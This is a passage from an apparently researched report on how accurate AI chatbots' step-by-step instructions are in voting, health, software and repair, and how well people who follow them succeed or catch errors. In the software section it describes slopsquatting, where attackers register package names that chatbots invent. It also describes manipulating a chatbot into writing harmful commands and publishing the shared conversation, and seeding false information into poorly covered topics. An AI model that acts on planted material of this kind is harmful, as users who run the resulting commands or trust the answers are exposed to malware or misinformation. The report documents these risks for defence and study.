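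Answers also depended on how broad the question was. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of identification, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine mentioned the signature check. A request for a whole procedure is also a broad question, so a follow-up question about each requirement may bring out exceptions that the first answer left out.

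Answers that cited no sources were much worse than the rest. Only about a third were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. Otherwise, the number of sources was a poor guide to quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were the two most accurate models, but Gemini cited about three times as many sources, and only 38% of its citations were to government sites, compared with 95% for GPT-5.5.

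The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because more answers were incomplete. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models answered fully 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English. Spanish-speaking voters were more likely to get the right basic answer without the deadline or exception they needed to act on it.

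An earlier test, reported in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), had a much better result. The researchers found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in September and October 2025, and none in 402 answers in January and February 2026.

This doesn't contradict the findings of de la Fuente and colleagues, mainly because States United asked common questions and counted wrong claims as errors, but not missing information. For example, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and none of these omissions counted as an error. In the second round, Google also replaced many of its written summaries with lists of links, which can't give a wrong deadline, so Google's zero means less than ChatGPT's. That round also covered three states instead of six, which makes the improvement harder to measure.

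Even so, chatbots have clearly improved since 2024. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* describes a test from that year in which Google's chatbot got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. In the same test, Meta's Llama 2 told Californians they could vote by text message through a service that doesn't exist. The models in the 2026 tests still occasionally invented details, but many of their worst answers gave outdated rules.

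Chatbots that perform well in one country may not do so in another. According to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*, researchers found that chatbots answered 34% of questions incorrectly before Scotland's election in May 2026. Some of the mistakes were about the election date and the identification voters needed.

Other official procedures may be even harder for models. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that elections get a lot of official guidance and press coverage, which models can draw on. Less visible civic procedures get less of both. Appealing against a benefits decision and renewing an unusual visa seem to be among these, so a good score on voting questions is weak evidence that a model would handle them reliably.

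### Health

ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* warns that general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok give expert-sounding answers even though regulators don't treat them as medical devices. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI deliberately left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

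Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* describes a chatbot wrongly approving a placement that would have left a patient at risk of burns. ECRI advises users to check a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source. This advice is sensible, but it helps least when someone has just been burned and needs to know what to do first.

We can't infer an error rate from ECRI's list. A widely used product can be a major hazard even if most of its answers are right, because a small share of bad answers can still reach many people. A placement question also differs from questions people ask at home, such as how long to hold a burn under running water.

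In the best-known case of harm, a 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of too much table salt (sodium chloride). He consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he arrived at an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, which is poisoning caused by long exposure to bromide. The news story *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* puts his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

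Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025 (abridged in the AI Incident Database as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They never saw the man's conversations with ChatGPT, so nobody can say exactly what it told him. It may have recommended sodium bromide as a food, or it may have listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as treating water, and the man may have applied that to his diet. If so, every sentence in the answer could have been true, but a good adviser would still have asked what the substitute was for.

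The case shows that someone can consult a chatbot, act on what he takes from it and become seriously ill. Some health mistakes also take a long time to notice. A driver may know within minutes that a jack is in the wrong place, but this man followed his new diet for three months before he went to hospital.

We can't tell from this case how common such harm is, because we don't know how many people asked similar questions and got good advice, or got bad advice and ignored it. Doctors are also more likely to publish a strange poisoning than a burn that healed badly, so published cases are a poor sample of the harm that occurs. We also don't know whether the man would have found the same idea through an ordinary web search. The model was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old, so the case is weak evidence about current chatbots.

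Press coverage made the evidence look stronger than it was. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a newspaper headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article. Still, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

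### Software

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that a single command can download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A chatbot's instructions for setting up a program often include such commands, and sometimes the package named in the command doesn't exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026 he gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers were invented. The share of answers with at least one invented name was lower, at 2.2% to 3.4%, because many answers name several packages or none.

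When answering questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, the models invented about 2% to 3% of the package names they gave, compared with about 5% for questions written by another language model. The Stack Overflow figure is probably a better guide for ordinary programming questions, although some of those questions may have been in the models' training data.

In a 2024 study, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the package names they suggested, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov repeated the study with five models in 2026. The best invented 3.6%, the same as the best commercial model in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has caught up with the commercial ones at 4.8%. None of the five is the strongest model now available, and all of them answered without looking anything up, so a chatbot that searches the package registry first could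 do much better.

Churilov originally published higher rates. He had compared the names with registry lists from 2025, so he counted some newer packages as invented. He had also counted some correct names as invented, because a package's name inside a program can differ from its name in the download command. When he checked the live registries in November 2026, the rates fell by about a fifth.

If a chatbot recommends a package that doesn't exist, the download command usually fails with an error message, and the user loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has noticed that chatbots invent that name and has published a harmful package under it, the command appears to work and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack takes little effort, because anyone with an email address can publish on these package registries, which don't review first-time uploads.

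Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and about six months later someone had registered 25 of them, or roughly 1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep the names away from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

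All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are only about 5% of the invented names, but they account for roughly 42% of the times that a model mentioned one. An attacker who registers one of them could therefore reach users of several chatbots. A user also can't safely check a package name by asking a second chatbot, which may invent the same one. Five of the six models would likewise have confirmed one another's mistake about the Arizona deadline.

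Looking the name up in the registry is a better but incomplete check, because harmful packages are listed there too. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore combine the lookup with a second program that examines the package's name and details for signs of trouble. The models they tested, which run on a user's own computer, invented packages at rates of 0% to 10% on routine coding questions and 40% to 73% on questions designed to draw out invented names. A user who asks for "the package that does X" when no such package exists may accidentally lead a model to invent one.

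Outdated instructions are a separate problem. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports that between 2.6% and 4.7% of the packages that four models recommended still worked but were no longer maintained. More than 10% of the outside files and services in each model's answers were missing. An abandoned package is usually harder to notice than a missing file, because it may work for years with a security hole that nobody will fix.

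Giving the model current documentation helps, but less than one might expect. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 recent changes to popular Python packages and asked 11 models to write code that used the new versions. When the models received only a short description of each change, about three-quarters of their answers adopted it, and 43% of those ran successfully. Full documentation raised that success rate to 66%. Asking the models to reason about the change or check their own code added about 11 percentage points.

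Ashik and colleagues used older models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so these figures are not current error rates. But the cause the researchers identified may persist in newer models. A model trained on many examples of an old command can keep using it even when the user's message contains the new one. Pasting the current manual into the chat is worthwhile, but the user still needs to check the answer against it.

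Most people's software questions are about menus and settings. Rahmani and colleagues tested models on many of these, and the valid-plan rates for Android procedures across the models were 78% and 67% on the two tasks that involved writing a plan. A mistake in such instructions is often easy to spot because the button they mention isn't on the screen.

Attackers can also plant harmful instructions where people or chatbots will find them. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page. An attacker could get a chatbot to write harmful commands, publish the conversation and wait for people to find it through a search engine. Because the page would be on the chatbot company's website, readers might take it for the company's advice, even though a stranger steered the conversation. Anyone who finds instructions this way should treat them like a stranger's forum post.

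Another method is to publish false information on subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so that a chatbot has little else to draw on. De la Fuente and colleagues refer to earlier work by their institute which found that this influenced chatbots' answers. They saw no sign of it in the sources the models cited about voting, where official information is plentiful.

### Why the fields differ

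Many of the voting errors arose because voting rules change quickly. Changing a wheel on a ten-year-old car works as it did when the car was new, but Arizona's deadline differed from the one in its older law, and Minnesota changed its witness rule in 2024. Even web search doesn't reliably solve this, because old pages stay online and may outnumber the new ones.

Differences between states suggest when a better model helps. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers right, and the best and worst models were 23 percentage points apart. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think that Arizona's current rules were hard for every model to find, while the other two states tested the models' ability to handle complicated rules. Each score is based on only about 30 answers, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right,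 switching to a stronger chatbot helps with complicated rules but does little for rules that have just changed, for which the official website is much safer.

Most of the invented package names had never been correct, so changes over time don't explain them. Churilov suggests that online tutorials often refer to packages by informal names, and that models extend naming patterns too far. Python package names follow less regular patterns than JavaScript ones, and all five models invented names more often in Python.

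Repair advice suffers most from missing information. A phone that won't charge may have a dirty socket, a worn-out battery or a damaged circuit board, and the owner's description may fit all three. A technician would look at the socket and take a measurement before choosing a repair. A chatbot that has to answer at once can only guess or list every possibility, which may be why GPT-5.4's repair advice so often lacked a clear next step.

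Missing facts do less harm when they are obviously missing. In the States United test, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers about where to find the nearest polling place, but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. Nobody can name a voter's polling place without an address, so the sensible answer is to send the voter to the official lookup page. A recent move can matter just as much, but a chatbot can write a confident answer without that information. In Ohio, several models gave wrong instructions to voters who had missed the deadline for changing their address.

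Reliability also seems to depend on how much expert knowledge is public, although the evidence for this is weaker. Rahman and colleagues noticed that models often gave generic or incomplete advice about Face ID, the face-recognition system on iPhones. Repairing it can require Apple's own diagnostic software and calibration procedures, which outsiders can't freely use or read about. The scores only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.4's English answers on Face ID and similar systems were among its least complete on phone repair, but they scored slightly above its average for correctness, and there were only 11 such questions.

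The voting test offers better support. The models failed 29% of ordinary questions in English but rejected 91% of the false or misleading claims that de la Fuente and colleagues gave them. They did best on specific claims about past election fraud, which journalists had already checked at length, and worse on vaguer worries about voting machines or ballot collection.

Models can leave out information even when it is public. The same voting rules applied to questions in English and Spanish, but the models left out more in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had the knowledge but failed to include it. A bilingual user will therefore probably get a more complete answer by asking in English.

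## Do people who follow AI instructions do the task better?

How2Bench, StepBench and the voting test graded the steps chatbots wrote without having anyone carry them out. In randomised trials, researchers assign people by chance to work with AI or with something else, then compare how well they do the task. In the two largest trials, people with AI did no better on the main measures than people without it. Smaller studies of live guidance, in which a system follows the user's progress through the task, had more encouraging results.

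### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In a trial from June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Everyone could search the web, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but weren't taught how to do the tasks, so they had to find their own instructions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

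The main measure was whether people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

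The results look somewhat better for AI when partial progress is counted. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but a small harm is possible. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

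The trial measured what AI adds to the many written guides and videos already on the web, so it doesn't show how AI compares with having no instructions. It also measured the effect of having access to AI, which some people in the AI group hardly used. Those who used it most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. That might mean more advice didn't help, or that people who were struggling asked more questions.

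### A trial of medical decisions with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a much larger trial with adults in the UK. The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are older than those in the laboratory trial.

Participants read about a patient, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being that person. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

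The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version of the experiment with language models simulating the users.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
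|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language models playing the users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right action about as often as people using AI, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For this task, a 2024 chatbot was no better than a web search and may have been worse.

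Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." His summary fits the results for identifying medical conditions better than those for choosing what to do. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so someone who followed them perfectly would still often have made the wrong choice.

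Developers often test chatbots with simulated users because it is cheap. But the simulated users did better than real people and had trouble with mostly different scenarios, so a chatbot could do well in such a test and still not help real people.

The trial tested a decision rather than a series of steps, so it is limited as evidence about procedures. Its participants also weren't ill. A person with a real headache would know more about it than someone reading a description, but might be too frightened or unwell to explain it clearly.

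### Live guidance

A system that can see the work can sometimes respond when someone picks up the wrong part, which a printed list can't do. Several small studies suggest that this helps.

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), Bellos, Li and colleagues had 12 students make tea, prepare two snacks and apply a tourniquet, a tight band that stops severe bleeding. Each student did each task three times, once without help, once with detailed paper instructions and once with a headset that watched the work and gave spoken and visual guidance. The order varied, so the researchers could compare first attempts, of which 70% succeeded with the headset, 29% with paper and 20% without help. Tasks took longest with the headset, at about 187 seconds each compared with 144 for paper.

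With so few students, the exact percentages mean little. The gap in success between paper and headset is also less clear than it looks, because people made mistakes at similar rates, in 18.4% of steps with paper and 16.4% with the headset. The headset may have prevented the few mistakes that ruined a task, or the gap may be partly luck.

The AI in this study took its steps from a stored library rather than making them up, and a language model helped to phrase them and to interpret what the user said. The result is therefore evidence that AI can deliver a known procedure well, but we can learn little from it about following steps that a chatbot has just written.

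The timing of feedback seems to matter too. In *TanCRAFT* (2026), people doing an assembly task made an average of 4.90 mistakes without feedback, 1.95 when the system reacted to mistakes, and 0.90 when it tried to warn them in advance. Success rates were 45%, 50% and 70% respectively. Reacting to mistakes more than halved the number of mistakes but barely raised the success rate, perhaps because some mistakes were hard to undo. Continuous feedback did as well as advance warnings, but people took longer and found it more demanding.

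For software, the most relevant study involved people who use screen readers, which are programs that read the screen aloud. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested AskEase, a tool whose guidance takes account of what the user is doing. Participants completed an average of 1.5 out of 2 unfamiliar computer tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools, which for eight of them included chatbots such as Gemini. Access to an AI was evidently not enough, and guidance that fitted their situation accounted for much of the improvement.

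Guidance can help even when it is imperfect. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset system that creates pictures and short videos of the next step in the user's own workspace. In a study with 24 people and four everyday tasks, the quality of the work was higher with this system than with ready-made guidance. Yet the researchers had already checked AI-generated pictures and videos for 15 tasks and found at least one fault in 67 of 86 pictures and 82 of 90 videos. They concluded that such guidance suits steps that are easy to undo and whose results are easy to see. For example, a slightly wrong picture could cause harm in a brake repair but not in garnishing a dish.

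In first aid, most of the evidence is about the quality of AI instructions rather than how well people carry them out. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, a tool that talks bystanders through reviving someone whose heart has stopped. It scored higher than human dispatchers in every comparison that used recordings of real emergency calls. But the scores came from checklists of what the coach should say, so they don't measure whether a bystander would have pressed hard enough or in the right place. The review *Digital therapeutics into geriatric cardiovascular emergency care* finds that AI voice guidance has worked in simulations but still needs trials in real emergencies.

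The way a coach gives instructions can change what people do. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* reports a randomised simulation with human dispatchers and untrained students. Simpler, action-focused prompts with some encouragement helped the students recognise a cardiac arrest and start chest compressions faster and more accurately. A chatbot could use the same kind of prompts, but the trial didn't test one.

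### How correct text leads to failure

The medical trial shows most clearly where good advice gets lost. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with real people, so some of the problem arose before the models answered. More was lost afterwards, as the people included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time.

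Part of the first loss came from details that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Similarly, someone whose phone won't charge may not think to mention that it got wet last week.

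The models were also sensitive to small differences in wording. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

People had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Similarly, a chatbot may offer three ways to clear a blocked drain, including the right one, without the user knowing which it is.

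How well instructions work also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to carry out 24 requests written by language models. People who also had reference information about the task succeeded in 73.9% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for people given the same requests without it. There was a similar kind of gap with requests written by humans, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

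A trial with professionals may be weak evidence about the public. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. Unlike a caseworker, someone applying for the first time may not know which rule a question is about.

Some skills are hard to put into words. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how a movement should look. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

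*Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 blind people, gives examples from the home. An AI app that described a manual's pictures told one person to "turn the knob" without saying which way or how far, although the manual's arrows showed the direction. Participants also said that instructions often didn't explain how to tell whether a step had worked. A sighted person can usually see whether it has, but much the same problem arises when the result is hidden, for example when a seal has to seat properly inside a pipe.

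People also skip steps that the text includes. One participant in the same study set up a printer that wouldn't start because a piece of protective tape was still in place. Both the manual and the AI app had mentioned the tape, but only among other instructions in the same step. A grader who compared the app's text with the manual would have found nothing missing. Putting each action in its own step would probably have helped more than adding information.

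People may not foresee such difficulties. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 older adults looked at AI-written solutions to technology problems without having to try them, and in 81.6% of responses they said they could follow the solution. People using AI in the laboratory trial lost confidence in it as they worked, so judgements made before starting are probably too optimistic.

### Do people learn enough to check the next set of instructions?

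Someone who has changed a wheel a few times can tell when instructions for doing it are wrong. If following AI instructions doesn't build this kind of knowledge, the user will be no better at catching a mistake the tenth time than the first.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python package. Both researchers did the work at or with Anthropic. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

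The AI group did worse on the quiz. A summary by Anthropic gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

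AI helped only a little. The people who used it weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. But all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
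|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

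These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would raise anyone's score. Still, the people in the last row, who kept asking the AI to find their errors, were the slowest and learned the least, so having a chatbot check a procedure is probably a poor way to learn how to check one.

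Changing a wheel also differs from pasting in code because the user has to do the work by hand, and so gets some practice whoever wrote the instructions. The headset study fits this idea. Students who first did a task with AI guidance later succeeded without help 67% of the time, compared with 50% for those who started with paper instructions. Unaided first attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, but most of the improvement may come from repetition, and the difference between headset and paper is small for a study of 12 people. There was no sign that the headset prevented learning.

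But doing a task again is easier than spotting a mistake in new instructions for it, and Bellos and colleagues tested only whether people could repeat the task. A driver might remember every step of changing a wheel without knowing why the nuts are loosened before the car is raised, and might accept a list with those steps reversed. None of these studies gave people a faulty procedure after a period of following good ones, which would be the most direct test.

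Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that current data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Records of AI use show what people ask for, but not whether they could do the task alone. Experiments measure that ability, but only in small groups and particular settings, and the results vary with how the AI helps.

### How far do these results apply to current models?

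The numbers from the main trials are already out of date. The medical trial used models from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin also used GPT-4o. Participants in the laboratory trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, because GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last few weeks. Neither 5.2% nor 34.5% is a reliable estimate of the success rate to expect with a chatbot in late 2026.

Newer models should help most with failures caused by incorrect AI text, which were common in the laboratory trial. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, so people with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Models have improved since then. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI output on tasks from the labour market, and newer models beat older ones by about the same amount regardless of task length. But these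 ratings measure output, and the medical trial is a good reason not to treat them as results for users.

Better models may also reduce the losses in conversation, for instance by asking whether the phone got wet, but this is less certain. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, which should help.

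The best evidence that a gap remains comes from the September 2026 study of written requests, because it used much newer models. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests, people without reference information succeeded in 58.0% of attempts, compared with 74.0% for people who had it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 51.0% and 77.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the best score on StepBench. The tasks were different, but a high score for text doesn't guarantee that an uninformed reader will succeed. However, the study used fixed requests, while a chatbot user can ask what a step means.

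Better-written instructions will probably help least with practical skill. An accurate description of a solder joint doesn't give someone a steady hand, although live pictures and feedback may help. Compared with these trials, AI advice in late 2026 is therefore probably most useful for tasks such as changing a phone's settings, where the user can easily describe the problem, see the result of each step and finish in a few taps.

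## How do users notice that an instruction is wrong?

Users can notice a mistake as soon as they read the instructions, when they compare them with another source, when a step has the wrong result, or after they have finished, sometimes months later.

| Point | What the user must know | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | How the task normally goes (to spot a contradiction, the text alone is enough) | Missing steps and plausible wrong values |
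| Comparison | Where to find a current source that fits the case | Errors that the other source shares |
| During a step | What the step should produce | Errors with no visible result, such as a wheel nut at the wrong torque |
| After the end | What the finished job should be like, and how long to watch it | Damage that appears late or seems to have another cause |

Contradictions, such as the one in the wooden-toy procedure, are the easiest errors to see. A missing step is harder to notice because the reader has to know that it belongs there. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, draws this distinction for documents that lawyers write with AI. A lawyer can look up an invented court case, but nothing on the page points to a relevant case that the AI missed, and according to the paper, the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work.

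That claim is a little too strong for procedures, because users can sometimes see that a step is missing. A list that goes from raising the car to fitting the spare has obviously skipped removing the old wheel. But in the apartment sale, nothing in the instructions showed that the waiting period was missing.

### Reading alone is weak

When Chang and colleagues hired people to grade procedures for How2Bench, many had trouble judging them by reading. In early trials, which produced 300 gradings, many annotators either marked every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked clear failures because the text read smoothly. They made these mistakes with a reference procedure in front of them, which a chatbot's user usually lacks. But they also had less reason to read carefully, because they weren't about to follow the steps themselves.

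Agreement among the annotators was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators mark about half of all procedures as failing, two of them would disagree on 50% by chance. An alpha of 0.273 would then mean that they disagree on about 36%.

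Chang and colleagues improved the training material, added examples, set a short test and kept the three people who did best. Agreement between them, measured by alpha, rose to 0.593, which corresponds to disagreement on about 20% of procedures. Some of that gain presumably came from picking better readers rather than from the training. The 0.593 covers only whether a procedure had any critical failure. On where the first failure occurred, the same three people reached an alpha of 0.307. A user may likewise sense that something is wrong without being able to say which step to fix.

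Users who know the field can still miss errors. In a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers overlooked the wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. That model is now old, and its mistakes may have been easier or harder to notice than those of current models.

A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), used plans instead of code. It mainly tested prompts that make people think harder about an AI's plan, but it also shows how well people find faults. The researchers gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Two plans were sound, and the others had a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. People judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones.

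Part of this result follows from a habit of approving plans, since someone who approves every plan will judge all the sound ones correctly but miss every fault. The result is also less certain than it looks, because a statistical model in the same paper that adjusts for differences between participants gives an effect in the opposite direction. Each kind of fault appeared in only one task, so the experiment can't show whether a missing step was harder to find than a wrong one.

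*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and did no better with planted factual errors, so people may not miss omissions more often than other mistakes. But doctors know what such a message should contain, while a first-time car owner doesn't know which steps a wheel change requires and would probably do worse on omissions than on contradictions.

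### Behaviour that goes with missed errors

How people work gives some clues about who will miss a mistake. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible mistakes in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how far those mistakes affected people's final submissions.

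People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start. After checking the chatbot's answer, they worked more independently and often edited text they had pasted. People with high overreliance more often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the mistake.

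These are correlations in a young group, with an average age of 22. Knowing little about a subject may make people both copy more and notice less, in which case copying less wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues also studied work on a screen, where copying is easy to see. In a repair, the nearest equivalent to skipping the initial reading is probably starting step one before reading the whole list. A driver who does that can't notice that the instruction to loosen the nuts comes after the instruction to raise the car.

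### Comparing with another source

A second source can help users notice a wrong instruction even when they don't know the subject. A voter who doesn't know Arizona election law can still see that the state's website gives a different deadline from the chatbot's. But the voter has to find the right page and be sure it is current. For a repair, the manual also has to match the model being repaired.

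When users check an instruction against another source, that source may be wrong too. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) compares AI-written and online tutorials for the same 20 computer tasks. One of the researchers judged 18 of the AI tutorials correct. The other two lacked a required step, but so did four of the online tutorials, even though people had verified them. Another five online tutorials left readers to work out how the steps applied to their task.

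The AI could see a picture of the user's screen, an advantage that chatbots often lack. The reviewer also judged the tutorials by reading them, a method with weaknesses of its own. Still, a disagreement between a chatbot and a website doesn't prove the chatbot wrong. Both may be right, since there is often more than one way to do a task. The AI tutorials always gave at least two methods, and most of their remaining mistakes were in the extra ones, such as a menu entry from another version of the program.

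### Noticing during a step, or too late

If a step has a visible result, carrying it out is a better test than reading it. In software, that result is often an error message. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors from compiling or running code written by seven language models. Some faults produce an error message while the program runs in some programming languages but not in others. The analysis leaves out programs that run normally but give a wrong answer, which are the hardest for a user to notice.

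Physical tasks have silent errors too. A wheel nut tightened to the wrong torque looks the same as one tightened correctly, and a user without a torque wrench can't tell them apart. Instructions that describe the expected result help users notice some errors, such as a cable in the wrong socket, but not those that leave no visible sign.

An unnoticed mistake can also make every later step wrong. *Lost in Instructions*, the study of blind people using household products, counted all steps after a mistake as wrong because the steps had a strict order. By this measure, participants using AI-generated instructions got fewer than half the steps right without human help. The AI's text didn't cause every mistake. In one task the instructions were clear, but pop-up advertisements on the web page led several people to skip or reorder steps.

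Some steps cause damage before the user can react, such as running a repair tool on a failing disk before copying it. Other damage takes much longer to appear, as in the bromide poisoning.

When the harm comes long after the instruction, the user also has to connect the two. A driver whose wheel works loose a week later may blame the road or the garage. A driver who does this doesn't learn that the instructions were wrong and may follow them again.

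### How often users question an answer in the chat

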